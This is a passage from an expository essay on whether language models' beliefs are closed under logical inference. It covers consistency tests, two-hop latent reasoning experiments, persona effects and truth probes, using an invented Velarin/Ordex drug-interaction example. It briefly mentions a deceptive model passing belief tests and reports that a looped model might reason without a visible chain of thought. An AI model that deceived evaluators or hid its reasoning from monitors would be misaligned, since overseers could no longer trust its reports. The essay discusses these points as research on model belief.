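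To illustrate the definition, Fierro and colleagues tested whether Llama-3-8B-Instruct, a small model released in 2024, knew that platypuses are mammals. According to its answers, platypuses are mammals, platypuses have fur, mammals do not lay eggs, and platypuses lay eggs. The researchers combined the last two answers into "Platypuses lay eggs and mammals do not". This implies that platypuses aren't mammals, so they concluded that the model did not meet the third condition and did not know that platypuses are mammals.

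The third condition, however, concerns a single believed statement, and neither of the model's answers alone implies that platypuses aren't mammals. Their conjunction does, but the model never asserted it. Attributing the conjunction to the model requires closure over several premises, which isn't part of the definition. The question about fur has a similar problem, because "Platypuses are mammals" entails that they have hair or fur only with the further premise that all mammals do.

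The alleged contradiction also depends on reading "mammals do not lay eggs" as a rule without exceptions. People who know about penguins can still say that birds fly without contradicting themselves. When Fierro and colleagues asked the same model to explain step by step whether platypuses are mammals, it wrote that they belong to the monotremes, which are mammals that lay eggs. Its earlier statement was apparently a generalisation to which it could name exceptions. It would have been better to ask whether any mammals lay eggs.

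Anyone testing models on drug interactions needs the same care. The warning *q*, that *nobody* taking Ordex should take *anything* containing somatine, allows no exceptions. A looser warning such as "People on Ordex should avoid somatine" might allow for a skin cream containing it, and a model that understood it that way could accept both premises and deny the conclusion without error.

Fierro and colleagues also offer a weaker standard, based on J. L. Austin's view that knowledge enables us to make correct and relevant predictions. It requires only that the model *probably* believe the relevant consequences of a statement, and they suggest a probability above 0.95. Relevance can depend on the statements themselves or on the task the model performs. By this standard, they say, Llama does know that platypuses are mammals, because most mammals don't lay eggs. But this fact about mammals doesn't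 show how likely Llama is to believe the relevant consequences of "platypuses are mammals", which is what the definition concerns. To estimate that, they would need a much larger sample of questions.

The weaker standard is still more sensible. It makes closure measurable and lets researchers choose consequences that matter for the model's job, such as *r* for a medical assistant. Passing wouldn't show that the model believed *r*, since *r* could be among the few consequences it missed.

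Fierro and colleagues also surveyed 105 people, about half of them philosophers and just over a third computer scientists. The respondents read an invented story in which a scientist establishes, partly by DNA analysis, that Francis Bacon wrote *Hamlet*. They then rated several statements about what knowing this involves. Among the philosophers, 49 percent disagreed with the statement that expressed knowledge as true belief, and 60 percent disagreed with the statement for Austin's view. Among the computer scientists, 52 percent agreed with the true-belief statement. Eleven percent of the philosophers and 34 percent of the computer scientists said that language models have knowledge now.

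The survey doesn't show whether either group thinks a believer must accept everything that follows from their beliefs. The questionnaire didn't mention this condition, called closure, so respondents were judging ordinary true belief. Fierro and colleagues left it out for brevity and acknowledge that this may have led some philosophers to reject the true-belief account.

### Whether models ought to be coherent

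Criticising a model for incoherence makes sense only if the model ought to be coherent. *Are language models rational?* distinguishes being irrational from being arational. A person with contradictory beliefs is irrational because she breaks a norm that applies to her, whereas a toaster is arational because no such norm applies to it.

The paper argues that truth is the standard of correctness for belief. Someone who imagines that she is the head chef of a French restaurant has made no mistake if she isn't, but if she believes it, her belief is defective just because it is false. The standard for the states of a model that has only been through pre-training is how well they help to predict text. Even a detailed but false picture of the world inside such a model would do its job if it predicted the text well. Hofweber and his co-authors conclude that a purely pre-trained model has no beliefs.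 It isn't under a norm of coherence either. People learn from a world that contains no contradictions, but the model learns from text that is full of them, and a perfectly coherent model would reproduce that text badly.

When developers fine-tune a model by rewarding truthful answers, its internal states acquire the further function of being true. Contradictory beliefs can't all be true, so a norm of coherence then applies. Connecting a model to a camera, or training it on text chosen for its truth, might have the same effect.

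Herrmann and Levinstein would disagree. On their criteria, a purely pre-trained model could have beliefs if it represented truth accurately and coherently and used the representation. The disagreement matters little for the assistants people consult about medicines, since developers normally fine-tune them. A more serious worry is that human raters reward answers they think are true, even when those answers are false. Hofweber and his co-authors mention this problem but leave it for later work.

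For credences, they rely on an argument by the philosopher James Joyce. The Brier score measures how far a set of credences is from the truth:

BR = (t₁ − c₁)² + … + (tₙ − cₙ)²,

where cᵢ is the credence in a statement and tᵢ is 1 if the statement is true and 0 if it is false. Lower scores are better. Joyce proved that for any credences that break the laws of probability, there are others that obey them and score better however the world turns out.

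In the drug example, the model has credences of 0.92 in *p*, 0.92 in *q* and 0.60 in *r*. Changing them to 0.84, 0.84 and 0.68 would exactly meet Adams's bound. If all three statements are true, the model's score would fall from 0.173 to 0.154. If only *p* is true, it would fall from 1.213 to 1.194. The new credences score better by at least 0.019 in all seven combinations that logic allows, so the change is guaranteed to improve the model's accuracy without any new information about medicines.

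This is a good argument for the normative reading of closure, in its probabilistic form. It does not support the constitutive reading, because a model that ought to be more confident of *r* may not be. The closest coherent credences, given above, raise the model's confidence in *r* but also lower its confidence in both premises, so the argument does not imply that the model should only raise its credence in *r*.

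Hofweber and his co-authors add that it is hard to tell whether a model is incoherent because it reasons badly or because it has accurately learned incoherent text. Suppose one leaflet in the training data gives Velarin's ingredients, another gives the Ordex warning, and a carelessly written web page says the two medicines are safe together. A model that affirms all three claims has learned its texts faithfully. To separate the two explanations, the researchers pre-trained a new model on partly artificial text in which they controlled the amount of contradiction, and the model's probabilities appeared to reflect that amount. The web page would explain the Velarin reply, but if truth is now the standard for the model's beliefs, at least one of the three is still defective.

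### Beliefs that guide action without cohering

Yamin, Tang and colleagues (2026), in *When Agents Say One Thing and Do Another*, judge a model's beliefs by whether the probability it reports explains its choices, and they propose two tests of this. In their view, a decision maker can "truthfully" hold beliefs that don't fully obey the laws of probability.

The first test is whether the model's reports include all the relevant information it has. Suppose a model reports a 30 percent chance of heart disease for each of a hundred patients, but diagnoses the disease in twenty of them. If those twenty turn out to have it more often than the others, the model was using information that its reports left out. The second test is whether, as the reported probability rises, the model's choices shift towards actions that are worth more if the patient is ill. Neither test requires knowing the model's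 preferences. Yamin and colleagues prove that if a model passes both, its choices match those of some approximately rational agent that holds the reported beliefs.

They tried this on four medical tasks: heart disease, diabetes, fever in children and crying in children. The models were DeepSeek R1, Llama 4 Scout and GPT-5, which was run with both high and minimal reasoning. For 200 cases per task, they asked each model for a probability in one context and a decision in another, where it could diagnose the condition, rule it out or defer.

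All 16 combinations of model and task failed the first test, though often by a small margin. Knowing the model's decision as well as its reported probability reduced the error in predicting the true diagnosis by about 5 or 6 percent on average for GPT-5 and DeepSeek, and by 15 percent for Llama. On the second test, the models' choices clearly moved in the right direction in nine combinations and clearly violated the requirement in only one.

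Yamin and colleagues also measured coherence separately, using the same kind of check as Potash but with a further fact about the patient in place of the newspaper's carefulness. The models were typically much less consistent than a simple statistical predictor trained on the true probabilities, and those that did well on the decision tests didn't necessarily do well on this check. The evidence is limited because so few models were tested, but it supports the claim that having beliefs that guide action is different from having coherent beliefs.

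Smolin and Wilder found that a model can look less coherent than it is. A model that calls an event 60 percent likely should accept a bet on it that pays two to one, and a model that refuses may seem to have no settled belief. In their experiments, weaker models often needed a higher degree of belief to act when the decision was framed as a bet, but their choices still varied with the single number that Smolin and Wilder inferred for each case. These models seemed to act differently on the same belief depending on how the question was framed. This effect largely disappeared in the strongest models, where a single reported probability predicted the other answers over 90 percent as well as all the remaining answers did together.

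On the behavioural view, a model could have a high credence in *p* and in *q* and a low one in *r*, and hold all three sincerely. Its belief in *p* would show when it told someone allergic to somatine to avoid Velarin, and its low credence in *r* would show when it reassured Ordex users. A researcher could check this with many pairs of medicines, asking for a probability of harm in one conversation and advice in another. If the model's warnings identified the dangerous pairs better than its stated probabilities did, it would know more than it reported.

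This approach has an advantage over belief⁺ because it leaves open what the model believes about *r* until its conduct provides evidence. But Yamin and colleagues caution that passing their tests means only that the report hasn't been shown to be false, and that a sophisticated deceiver could pass. Davidson's condition still applies, so there is a limit to how incoherent the model's beliefs can be.

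### Weights, conversation or persona

Whether a model's beliefs are incoherent also depends on which of them belong to the same believer. *Where is the Mind?* (Beckmann and Butlin, 2026) compares several candidates for the believer. The hardware is a less plausible candidate than the four in the table, because a company may process successive messages of one conversation in New York, Texas and California, and a single chip serves many users at once. The table shows what each of the four implies for the drug example.

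| Candidate believer | What it consists of | Does one believer hold both *p* and *q*? |
|---|---|---|
| The model | The weights, wherever they run | Yes, if it learned both facts in training |
| One conversation | The weights running on the text of that conversation | Yes, if both facts are available in that conversation |
| A persona in one conversation | The stretch of a conversation in which the model keeps one character | As above, but a change of character brings a new believer |
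| A persona across conversations | The mechanisms behind one character, wherever it appears | Yes, if the same character affirmed both and the model learned both in training |

Beckmann and Butlin report that Chalmers, in another paper, objects to treating the weights as the believer. His reason is that the weights don't change during a conversation and produce very different behaviour in different conversations. He prefers to treat the whole conversation as the believer, even if the company switches models halfway through. The philosopher Jonathan Birch doubts that any believer lasts that long, because he thinks little more than the written transcript connects one forward pass with the next.

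Beckmann and Butlin answer Birch by describing how attention carries information from earlier positions to later ones. When the model Llama 3 70B predicts the token after position 101, it can draw on 64,000 links to earlier positions. Some of the information passed along such links never appears in the transcript. When Claude wrote a line to rhyme with "grab it", a representation of "rabbit" was active before the line's first word and shaped the words that followed. A different model taking over halfway through might plan another rhyme. Beckmann and Butlin therefore think that one model running on one conversation is a better candidate than the conversation as a whole.

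These links don't extend from one conversation to another, so on this view the three conversations about Velarin and Ordex involve three believers. The believer in the Ordex user's conversation may still have believed *p* and *q*, if both are in the shared weights. But the answers in the other two conversations are then only evidence of what it believed.

The persona views complicate this further. Beckmann and Butlin use "persona" to mean a stable character with fairly coherent beliefs and values. A chatbot's usual persona is a helpful assistant, but long conversations or narrow training can bring out others. In a small experiment, they took a conversation that had led the model Qwen 3 32B to speak as a conscious being, and asked the model ten times who it was. It called itself a "ghost in the machine" every time. When they altered only the stored activations from its earlier replies, moving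 them towards the assistant persona, it called itself a language model all ten times.

Beckmann and Butlin also cite Lampinen and colleagues, who found that the direction in a model's activations that separates true from false statements depends on the persona. Ordinary role-play seems to have a shallower effect, since Sturgeon and colleagues found that a model playing a historical figure kept most of its usual representation of what is true. So if a user asks a model to play a Victorian doctor and the model affirms *q* in that role, this may tell us little about what the assistant believes. The research on personas is recent, and much of it uses smaller open models. Beckmann and Butlin don't claim to have settled which candidate is right.

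Whether premises can be pooled depends on how much belief varies between conversations that run on the same weights. In Smolin and Wilder's experiment with several openings, the choice of opening accounted for about half of the variation within a case. They also gave 16 different requests after every opening and used some of the answers to predict others. Answers that followed a different opening had some predictive value, but answers that followed the same opening were generally better predictors, sometimes by a wide margin.

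The shared weights therefore justify some pooling, but a model that says "yes" to *p* in one conversation and to *q* in another may not say "yes" to both in a third. If it affirms each premise in 90 percent of new conversations, it could affirm both in as few as 80 percent. The variation may be smaller for a plain fact about ingredients than for the uncertain questions in the experiment, such as who the werewolf is, but a cautious researcher would measure it.

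The experiment also suggests a better way to test for closure. A researcher can stop the Ordex conversation just before the model replies and make three copies of it. She asks about Velarin's ingredients in the first, the Ordex warning in the second and the combination in the third. The copies start from the same state, and none presents the model with both premises. If the model affirms *p* and *q* but denies *r*, she can no longer attribute the conflict to differences between conversations.

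## Do models draw the inference? Consistency tests and two-hop questions

Whether a model that accepts *p* and *q* also accepts *r*, which they jointly entail, is partly an empirical question. Some researchers ask a model about the premises and the conclusion separately and count the contradictions. Others ask a single question that the model can answer only by combining two facts it already has, and don't let it write anything before the answer.

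### Asking about the premises, then the conclusion

Leap-of-Thought, a data set from 2020, contains triples such as "a bird has a wing", "a blackbird is a bird" and "a blackbird has a wing". Like the inference about Velarin, this one applies a general statement to a particular case. In *Evaluating Language Model Character Traits*, Ward, Yang and colleagues (2024) gave 14 models these statements one at a time and asked them to answer only yes or no. They counted a triple as a test only if the model accepted both premises, and as a violation if it also rejected the conclusion. They discarded 593 of the 1,289 triples because the labels were wrong or the statements were neither clearly true nor clearly false.

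On the remaining 696, the models accepted the conclusion in 72.6 percent (Claude 2.0) to 88.6 percent (Claude Instant 1.2) of valid tests, with GPT-4 at 84.7 percent. So in 11 to 27 percent of cases, these models, all from 2024 or earlier, rejected a conclusion whose premises they had accepted. Ward and his co-authors also ran the inference backwards. A model that accepts that a blackbird is a bird but denies that it has a wing should deny that birds have wings, and the models did so 79 to 90 percent of the time.

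These figures don't show clearly how often the models inferred anything. A model that learned directly from its training text that blackbirds have wings will pass without drawing an inference. Coherence correlated strongly with plain accuracy across the models (0.83), as one would expect if the models were mostly recalling three separate facts. A model can also fail without contradicting itself. "A bird has a wing" may be a loose generalisation, like the one about egg-laying in the platypus test. And a forced "yes" to each premise may express a credence of only 0.7. Adams's bound then allows a credence of 0.4 in the conclusion, which makes "no" the right forced answer.

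According to the survey *Empowering LLMs with Logical Reasoning* (2025), Ghosh and colleagues (2025) studied more complicated statements in fact-checking. They built three data sets from knowledge graphs, which store facts as links between things, and tested whether a model's verdicts followed the logical rules for implication, "and" and "or". A model that accepts "Velarin is a painkiller and contains somatine" but rejects "Velarin contains somatine" would break the rule for "and". Mainstream models did poorly on complex queries, and Ghosh and colleagues proposed training them further on facts from the graphs. The survey distinguishes this logical consistency from factual consistency, which is agreement with the individual facts in a knowledge base. A model could have thoroughly false beliefs about medicines and still be logically consistent.

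On tests with right and wrong answers, a model may look inconsistent merely because it is bad at the task. Tsujimura, Rikters and colleagues (2026) avoided this in *Assessing the Belief Consistency of Large Language Models* by writing multiple-choice questions on which every option is correct. They then extended the context and checked whether the model's later belief was consistent with its earlier one. Greater size alone didn't make models more consistent, but further pre-training on code and mathematics did. The models with that extra training also made more logical errors, so keeping a belief steady as the context grows is evidently a different skill from reasoning without mistakes.

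Software outside the model can also impose consistency. In an early method, which *Maieutic Prompting* (2022) describes, the model gives reasons for its answer and then reasons for those reasons. It might deny that Captain Kirk is part of *Star Wars* because he is a character in *Star Trek*. The method scores the model's belief in each explanation *E* by asking about both *E* and its negation:

*w* = (P(true | *E*) − P(true | not *E*)) / (P(true | *E*) + P(true | not *E*)).

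If the model gives "true" a probability of 0.9 for *E* and 0.1 for its negation, *w* is 0.8. If it gives 0.9 for both, *w* is zero, even though each answer looks confident. Another score measures how well the explanation fits the answer it should support. A system that uses these scores to choose its answers can be more coherent than the model inside it. That coherence is a reason to attribute beliefs to the whole system, but it is no evidence that the model draws the inferences when it answers alone.

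### Two facts, one question

"Who is the spouse of the performer of *Imagine*?" is a two-hop question. The first hop goes from the song to John Lennon, and the second from Lennon to Yoko Ono. Lennon is the bridge that links the two facts, as somatine links Velarin with the Ordex warning. Models often answer both single questions correctly but get the combined question wrong. This is called the compositionality gap. But a correct answer about real people is weak evidence that the model drew the inference, because many documents that mention the song also mention Ono.

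Balesni, Korbak and Evans (2024), in *Lessons from Studying Two-Hop Latent Reasoning*, avoided this problem by inventing 693 triplets of a person, that person's spouse and the spouse's birthplace. For instance, Russ is married to Hay, and Hay was born in Showing. They then fine-tuned Llama 3 8B, Qwen 2.5 7B, GPT-4o-mini and GPT-4o on the single facts from every triplet, each in 30 wordings. For 450 of the triplets, the training text also contained the joined question ("In which city was Russ's spouse born?"), answered both with and without written steps, so that the models could learn how to handle such questions. For the other 243, the joined question appeared only in the test.

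All four models recalled the single facts perfectly and did well on the new joined questions when they could write out the steps. When they had to name the city immediately, they did no better than chance. For Llama and Qwen, Balesni and his co-authors could also measure the probability given to the right city, which was about the same as for a city taken at random from another triplet. If we read these probabilities as credences, having both premises did not raise the models' credence in the conclusion.

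Llama could make the same inference under two other conditions. After training on documents that contained both facts, it answered some joined questions immediately. It also did so without fine-tuning when the prompt listed both facts alongside the facts for ten other triplets. Balesni and colleagues suggest that a shared document lets training link Russ directly with Showing, and that a shared prompt lets attention reach both facts at once.

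In their last experiment, each question combined an invented fact with one from pre-training. For example, they taught Llama that the favourite programming language of Nadia Hassan-Virtanen, an invented person, is Scala, and then asked who created her favourite language. Across 17 such data sets, the model recalled the invented facts more than 99 percent of the time and the real ones about 65 percent of the time. It correctly answered roughly 20 percent of the questions that required both. No document could have linked an invented person with the creator of Scala, so the model must have been joining the facts without writing out the intermediate step. But it did so for only about a third of the questions for which it seems to have known both facts.

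### Why one pass may not be enough

A forward pass runs through a model's layers in a fixed order, and the model seems to store each fact mostly in a few neighbouring layers. Suppose the link from *Imagine* to Lennon is in layer 10 and the link from Lennon to Ono is in layer 20. The model can retrieve Lennon at layer 10 and use him to retrieve Ono at layer 20. If the two links are swapped, the model retrieves Lennon only at layer 20, after it has passed the layer that links him to Ono. Writing "John Lennon" solves the problem, because the name is then in the context when the next pass starts from the first layer.

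The order in which the layers store the two facts can't fully explain the chance result. If facts were spread evenly over the layers, about half of the pairs would be in the right order by luck, and accuracy should have been at least 50 percent. Balesni and colleagues also forced the right order by letting only the lower layers of Llama learn whom people were married to and only higher layers learn where the spouses were born. Accuracy stayed at chance. It also stayed at chance when they rewarded the model during training for representing the bridge partway through the forward pass.

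They suspect that the bridge has to play two roles, and that training prepares the model for each one separately. Training on "Russ's spouse is Hay" teaches the model to produce the word "Hay", and training on "Hay was born in Showing" teaches it what to do after reading "Hay". Neither requires that the internal state that leads the model to produce "Hay" can also be used to look up facts about Hay.

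Experiments with small networks support this idea. In *Why Knowing Both Hops Is Not Enough*, Zhang, Wang and colleagues (2026) trained an eight-layer transformer from scratch on artificial facts. It learned every fact, and it could combine new pairs if the second fact had already served as the second step of a two-hop question in training. If that fact had appeared only on its own, the network always failed, even though its lower layers had correctly found the bridge. For single facts, the lower layers also found the answer, so the upper layers had learned only to turn a finished answer into a word. When Zhang and colleagues made the network run the same four layers twice, feeding the first run's results into the second, it succeeded on every type of pair.

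Lin, Chen and Xu (2025), in *Unveiling the Mechanisms of Multi-Hop Reasoning in Transformers via Identity Bridge*, found a simpler remedy. They added training examples in which the network simply repeats the name of each bridge, which ties the word as output to the word as input. The networks then answered two-hop questions almost perfectly in the simplest setting, but accuracy fell as the number of relations rose from one to nine. Training had linked the first item directly with the final answer, so the networks weren't reasoning step by step. In ordinary fine-tuned language models, correct answers were associated with similar direct links. Lin, Chen and Xu also cite evidence that a model's activations can reveal the answer before they reveal the bridge, the effect named in the title of *Layer-Order Inversion* (2026). So models probably retrieve one fact after another, layer by layer, in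 only some of the cases where they answer correctly.

Direct links make it harder to tell when a model drew an inference. Suppose that training on the ingredient and the warning had linked Velarin directly with danger for Ordex users, although no document contained that link. The model would then have inferred *r* from *p* and *q* during training rather than when the user asked. It would have *r* stored as an explicit belief, and the weight-editing test for derived answers might classify *r* as learned separately.

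Longer inferences are much harder to fit into one pass. In *Language models can learn implicit multi-hop reasoning*, Yao, Du and colleagues trained small transformers on questions with two, three and four hops. The number of layers needed grew linearly with the number of hops, and the amount of training data needed grew exponentially. A chain of obvious steps therefore soon becomes too long for any given model to complete without writing out the steps, which is one more reason not to say that models believe everything such chains entail.

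### Facts a model can say but not use

Researchers who edit a model's knowledge find the same failure. They change the weights so that the model gives a new answer to a factual question, then check whether it also accepts the consequences. MQuAKE and RippleEdits are standard collections of such checks, and edited models usually fail them.

After fine-tuning on the statement that a certain woman is now a citizen of Japan, a model answers "Japan" when asked for her country. But when asked who is head of state of the country she is a citizen of, it may name the head of state of her old country or simply reply "Japan". Shi (2026) argues in *Write Facts the Way Models Read Them* that this happens because fine-tuning stores "Japan" as a word to output. The later steps can look up the head of state only if the model represents Japan as the country in question from the middle layers onwards.

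Many MQuAKE questions don't test for this problem because their answer is the new fact. For example, a question might ask for the citizenship of a book's author just after the author's citizenship was edited. Models answer 81 to 89 percent of such questions correctly after ordinary fine-tuning. Shi therefore collected 213 questions in which the new fact is only an intermediate step towards the answer. Qwen2.5-7B answered 30 percent of them correctly after ordinary fine-tuning. It scored 54 percent on the same chains with their original facts, which it had learned in pre-training. After training with Shi's method, it scored 71 percent.

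The method adds one main requirement to ordinary fine-tuning. Let *h* be the model's activations, at a chosen layer, at the end of a phrase such as "the country of citizenship of Lena Hart", and let *e* be the original model's activations at the same layer when it reads "Japan" in "This is about Japan". Training then also reduces

‖*h* − *e*‖² / ‖*e*‖²,

which is the squared distance between the two relative to the size of *e*. A second term keeps the facts about other people where they were. The training text contains no two-hop questions, so practice at joining facts can't explain the improvement. A rival method that does add practice questions, CaKE, scored only 0.27.

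Measurements inside the model support the diagnosis. The relative distance was 0.70 before any training, 0.79 after ordinary fine-tuning, and 0.16 with Shi's method. Shi also took models trained by several existing methods and replaced only their activations at the bridge with those for the new country. This raised Qwen's score on a fill-in-the-blank version of the questions from between 0.21 and 0.28 to about 0.55. The models could already take the second step and had lacked only the right starting point for it.

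Shi's fine-tuned models reported new facts, such as that the woman was Japanese, correctly 97 to 100 percent of the time, which suggests an explicit belief. Yet the same models often treated her as a citizen of her old country when another answer depended on her citizenship. *When Role-playing, Do Models Believe What They Say?* (2026) tests for belief by looking for this kind of conflict. After a model makes a false claim, it gets a follow-up question whose answer depends on whether the claim is true. A grader then marks the reply as consistent with belief in the claim, inconsistent with it, hedged or incoherent. Shi's models would usually fail this test if they had to answer at once. It would be hasty to conclude that they lack the belief, because a model may believe a claim but be unable to work out the consequence in a single pass. A fairer version would let the model write out its reasoning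 first.

An access table describes the model better than a plain yes or no. The model has "Japan" available when asked for the woman's country, but often still has her old country when asked for her country's head of state. Shi's measurements also indicate which information is active, independently of the answers. Among models trained by methods that left the bridge mostly unrepaired, accuracy was 36 to 45 percent on questions where the activations at the bridge were closer to the new country than to the old one in most of the relevant layers, and 14 to 24 percent on the rest. The difference isn't large, but it is the kind of independent evidence that Norby said was missing.

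A missed conclusion counts against closure only if the believer had the premises. If fine-tuning teaches a model a fact only as the answer to one question, the chance result for Russ and Hay tells us more about fine-tuning than about inference. On Balesni's test with one invented and one real fact, Shi's method raised Llama's score from 0.17 to 0.49, out of a possible 0.67 given the real facts it knew. Qwen's score of 0.54 on facts from pre-training is better evidence of a failure to infer, although Qwen didn't know all of the second facts either.

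An even shorter inference can fail. A model that has learned a fact in the form "*A* is *B*" often can't produce it when the question starts from *B*, a failure known as the reversal curse. Balesni and colleagues note that it affects models pre-trained on ordinary text as well as fine-tuned ones, and arranged the facts in their shared documents to avoid it. "Russ's spouse is Hay" and "Hay is Russ's spouse" entail each other, so even single-premise closure fails here. The model is in the same position as Jack with his neighbour in 23-H.

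### What recent models can do without writing

To test whether models join facts learned in pre-training, researchers have to exclude questions that a model could answer from a remembered association. Yang, Kassner and colleagues, in *Do Large Language Models Perform Latent Multi-Hop Reasoning without Exploiting Shortcuts?*, dropped every question whose first and last items might have appeared together in training text. The best models joined 80 percent of the pairs of facts they knew when the item linking the two facts was a country, but 5 percent when it was a year, as in asking which country hosted the Summer Olympics in the year Scarlett Johansson was born. So even one model, given questions of one form, can join some kinds of facts much more often than others.

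Wrong answers can show how far a model got in an inference. Yavuz (2026), in *Are Causal Neuron Circuits Unique and Transferable?*, gave three small models 20 two-hop questions. The models got nearly all the individual facts right but answered only 11 or 12 of the two-hop questions correctly as first worded. Their wrong answers were typically the bridge, such as "Denmark" for the capital of Hamlet's country. A model that gives the bridge has taken the first step and stopped. In the drug example, it would identify somatine as an ingredient of Velarin but not check that against the warning.

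In *ImplicitHop*, Detkov, Karish and colleagues (2026) made a much larger comparison of how well models join facts from memory and facts from the prompt. They built chains of real facts, such as the birth year of the director of *Jaws*, and used a chain to test a model's memory only if the model could answer each question in it. With reasoning switched off, DeepSeek, Kimi and Nemotron joined two facts from memory 37 to 64 percent of the time, and four or more facts at most 12 percent of the time. For the prompt test, Detkov and colleagues stated the facts in the prompt under invented names and mixed in 16 irrelevant chains. All three models then joined two facts every time and three facts at least 94 percent of the time.

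These results directly test closure under obvious inference. Joining two such facts is obvious to these models, since they do it without error when both are in the prompt. The principle therefore implies that they believed every conclusion whose premises they knew. But when they had to recall the facts from memory, they got 36 to 63 percent of those conclusions wrong. A defender of the principle can say that the models believed the conclusions but couldn't produce them. In that case, knowing what a model believes is little help in predicting what it will say.

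Models fail at some short inferences even when the premises are in the prompt. Detkov and colleagues also gave models a list of links in a random network of 50 to 60 points. The same three models could name a direct neighbour of a given point 99 to 100 percent of the time, but a point exactly two links away only 9 to 40 percent of the time. In *Physics of Language Models* (2026), researchers pre-trained models with up to eight billion parameters on a trillion tokens and gave them seven short sentences. Three stated people's birth years, three said that someone else was born in the same year as one of them, and the last asked for one of those other people's birth years. No model reliably beat the 33.3 percent expected from guessing, though any reader can make this inference at a glance.

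The leading commercial models are better than their predecessors at combining remembered facts without writing out their reasoning. In *Recent LLMs can do 2-hop and 3-hop latent no-CoT reasoning*, Greenblatt (2026) asked questions such as which element's atomic number equals the age at which Tesla died. GPT-4 answered 9.7 percent of the two-hop questions correctly, Claude Opus 4 answered 31 percent, and Gemini 3 Pro answered 60 percent. On three-hop questions, Gemini reached 34 percent and Opus 4 only 7 percent, and on four-hop questions every model was at or near chance. Gemini's figures are less certain because Greenblatt couldn't switch off its reasoning and had to suppress it indirectly. Opus 4 rose to 52 percent on a selection of better-known facts, so part of the difficulty is recalling the facts quickly enough.

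Meaningless text also helped. When the prompt ended by counting from 1 to 300, Gemini's two-hop score rose from 46 to 60 percent and Opus 4's rose from 17 to 31 percent. The numbers are unrelated to Tesla or the elements, but they give the model more positions at which to compute before it answers.

The drug example may be easier than these questions. A model must recall Tesla's age at death before it can look up the element. With the two medicines, it can look up two facts at the same time, what Velarin contains and what Ordex users must avoid, and then compare them. Greenblatt found that models were better at combining two separately recalled facts than at following one fact to the next. Asked for the sum of two numbers it had to recall, such as an atomic number and someone's age at death, Gemini was right 89 percent of the time. Claude Opus 4.5, which did worse than Opus 4 on questions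 with successive hops, was right 86 percent of the time. To learn whether a model can connect Velarin with the warning, testers should therefore use questions about pairs of medicines and not rely on scores for spouses and birthplaces.

OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra went further still. In *GPT-6 Astra can do a lot of multi-hop reasoning*, Subramani compared it with the company's GPT-5.6 Sol on 24 prompts and collected at least 20 answers per prompt from each model. OpenAI's software reported no reasoning tokens for any answer. In one group of prompts, the model had to find a capital city, then the inventor its airport is named after, then the number of letters in the inventor's surname, and then the element with that atomic number. Subramani lengthened the chain by describing the city less and less directly.

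| How the question identified the city | GPT-6 Astra correct | GPT-5.6 Sol correct |
|---|---|---|
| Belgrade, by name | 100% | 30% |
| The capital farthest downstream on the Danube | 70% | 0% |
| The same, on the longest river through Ulm | 62% | 4% |
| The same, on the longest river through Einstein's birthplace | 20% | 0% |

Subramani calls the study unsystematic, and he chose these prompts because he found them instructive. But he wrote many of the questions himself, so Astra is unlikely to have memorised the answers. He estimates that Astra can handle at most four or five hops when some of the facts are fairly rare, compared with two or three for Sol.

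Astra's design may explain part of the difference. Kahn (2026), in *Why are AI safety experts alarmed by reports OpenAI's Astra model uses "recurrent depth"?*, covers reports that the model sends its activations through the same layers more than once. Raschka, in *GPT-6 Astra, Looped Transformers*, treats these reports as rumours and questions whether looping has anything to do with hiding a chain of thought. If the reports are right, Astra can use a fact it finds late in one pass to look up another early in the next, so the order in which its layers store the facts would no longer be a problem. Looping improved Zhang and colleagues' small network in this way. But Subramani's comparison can't separate looping from other differences between the two models. OpenAI's explanation, which Subramani finds unsatisfying, is that Astra is simply more intelligent.

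### Three grades of inference

The experiments suggest a three-grade scale for describing what a model does with premises it accepts, illustrated here with the drug example.

| Grade | Result when the model accepts *p* and *q* | What the model says about Velarin and Ordex |
|---|---|---|
| Drawn in one pass | It gives the conclusion with no written steps | Warns the user in its first words |
| Drawn only with written reasoning | It misses the conclusion when it answers at once, but reaches it after writing out steps | Warns the user only after writing that Velarin contains somatine |
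| Not drawn | It misses the conclusion even after writing out steps | Never warns the user, or warns only by luck |

A grade applies to one model, one inference and one way of asking. Qwen2.5-7B might draw a conclusion in one pass from a fact it learned in pre-training, but fail after an edit to that fact. The top grade should include answers a model gives after counting from 1 to 300, because the count contains none of the reasoning. It should also include answers from looped models. "One pass" then means the model wrote down none of the steps, however many times it ran its layers.

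To assign a grade, a tester first checks that the model accepts the premises, ideally in separate copies of the same conversation. She then asks for the conclusion many times, both with and without room for written steps. She also needs pairs of medicines that are safe together, because otherwise a model that warns against every combination would get the top grade without drawing any inference. She must also check that no document in the training data states the conclusion outright. Invented medicines make this easy, but a model can learn about them only from fine-tuning, which makes joining facts unusually hard, or from the prompt, which makes it unusually easy.

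If a model infers *r* in one pass, under many wordings and without a reminder of *p* or *q*, then it has *r* available whenever a question combines the two. On Elga and Rayo's view, that is most of what believing *r* requires. It would make little practical difference if one said instead, with Bjerring and Skipper, that each question creates the belief anew, because the model would still have the belief each time a question called for it.

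A model that infers *r* only in writing is like the pharmacist before anyone prompts her. It may come to believe *r* as it writes, but its premises alone don't justify saying it believed *r* beforehand. If it doesn't infer *r* at all, it believes at most *p* and *q*. If it also misses most other conclusions of this kind, Davidson's and Cherniak's arguments give a reason to doubt that it believes even *p* and *q*.

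Even a high success rate leaves some uncertainty about a particular reply. Gemini 3 Pro immediately answered 60 percent of Greenblatt's two-hop questions correctly, so sincere failures are common with facts of that kind. A researcher would want to know a model's success rate on very similar questions, asked in the same way and with nothing to gain from a false answer, before concluding that the model had drawn *r* when it told the Ordex user that Velarin was fine.

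## Probes and eliciting latent knowledge

Success rates on similar questions can make it likely that the model had connected Velarin with the Ordex warning, but they don't show what happened in the conversation with the Ordex user. A truth probe gives more direct evidence because it takes the model's activations as input, not the model's words. If the probe marks *r* as true, a researcher may conclude that the model believed the combination was dangerous, but only after ruling out that the probe itself derived *r* from the model's separate beliefs.

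### How researchers train a truth probe

The training statements are ones that researchers can label with confidence, such as "Tripoli is a city in Libya" and "Rome is the name of a country". For each one, the probe receives the model's activations at the last word, because those at earlier words carry no trace of later ones. The simplest probes then compute

T(*s*) = σ(*θ* · *h*),

where *h* is the list of activations for the statement *s*, *θ* is a list of weights of the same length, and σ turns any number into one between 0 and 1. Training adjusts *θ* until the reading T(*s*) is close to 1 for true statements and close to 0 for false ones.

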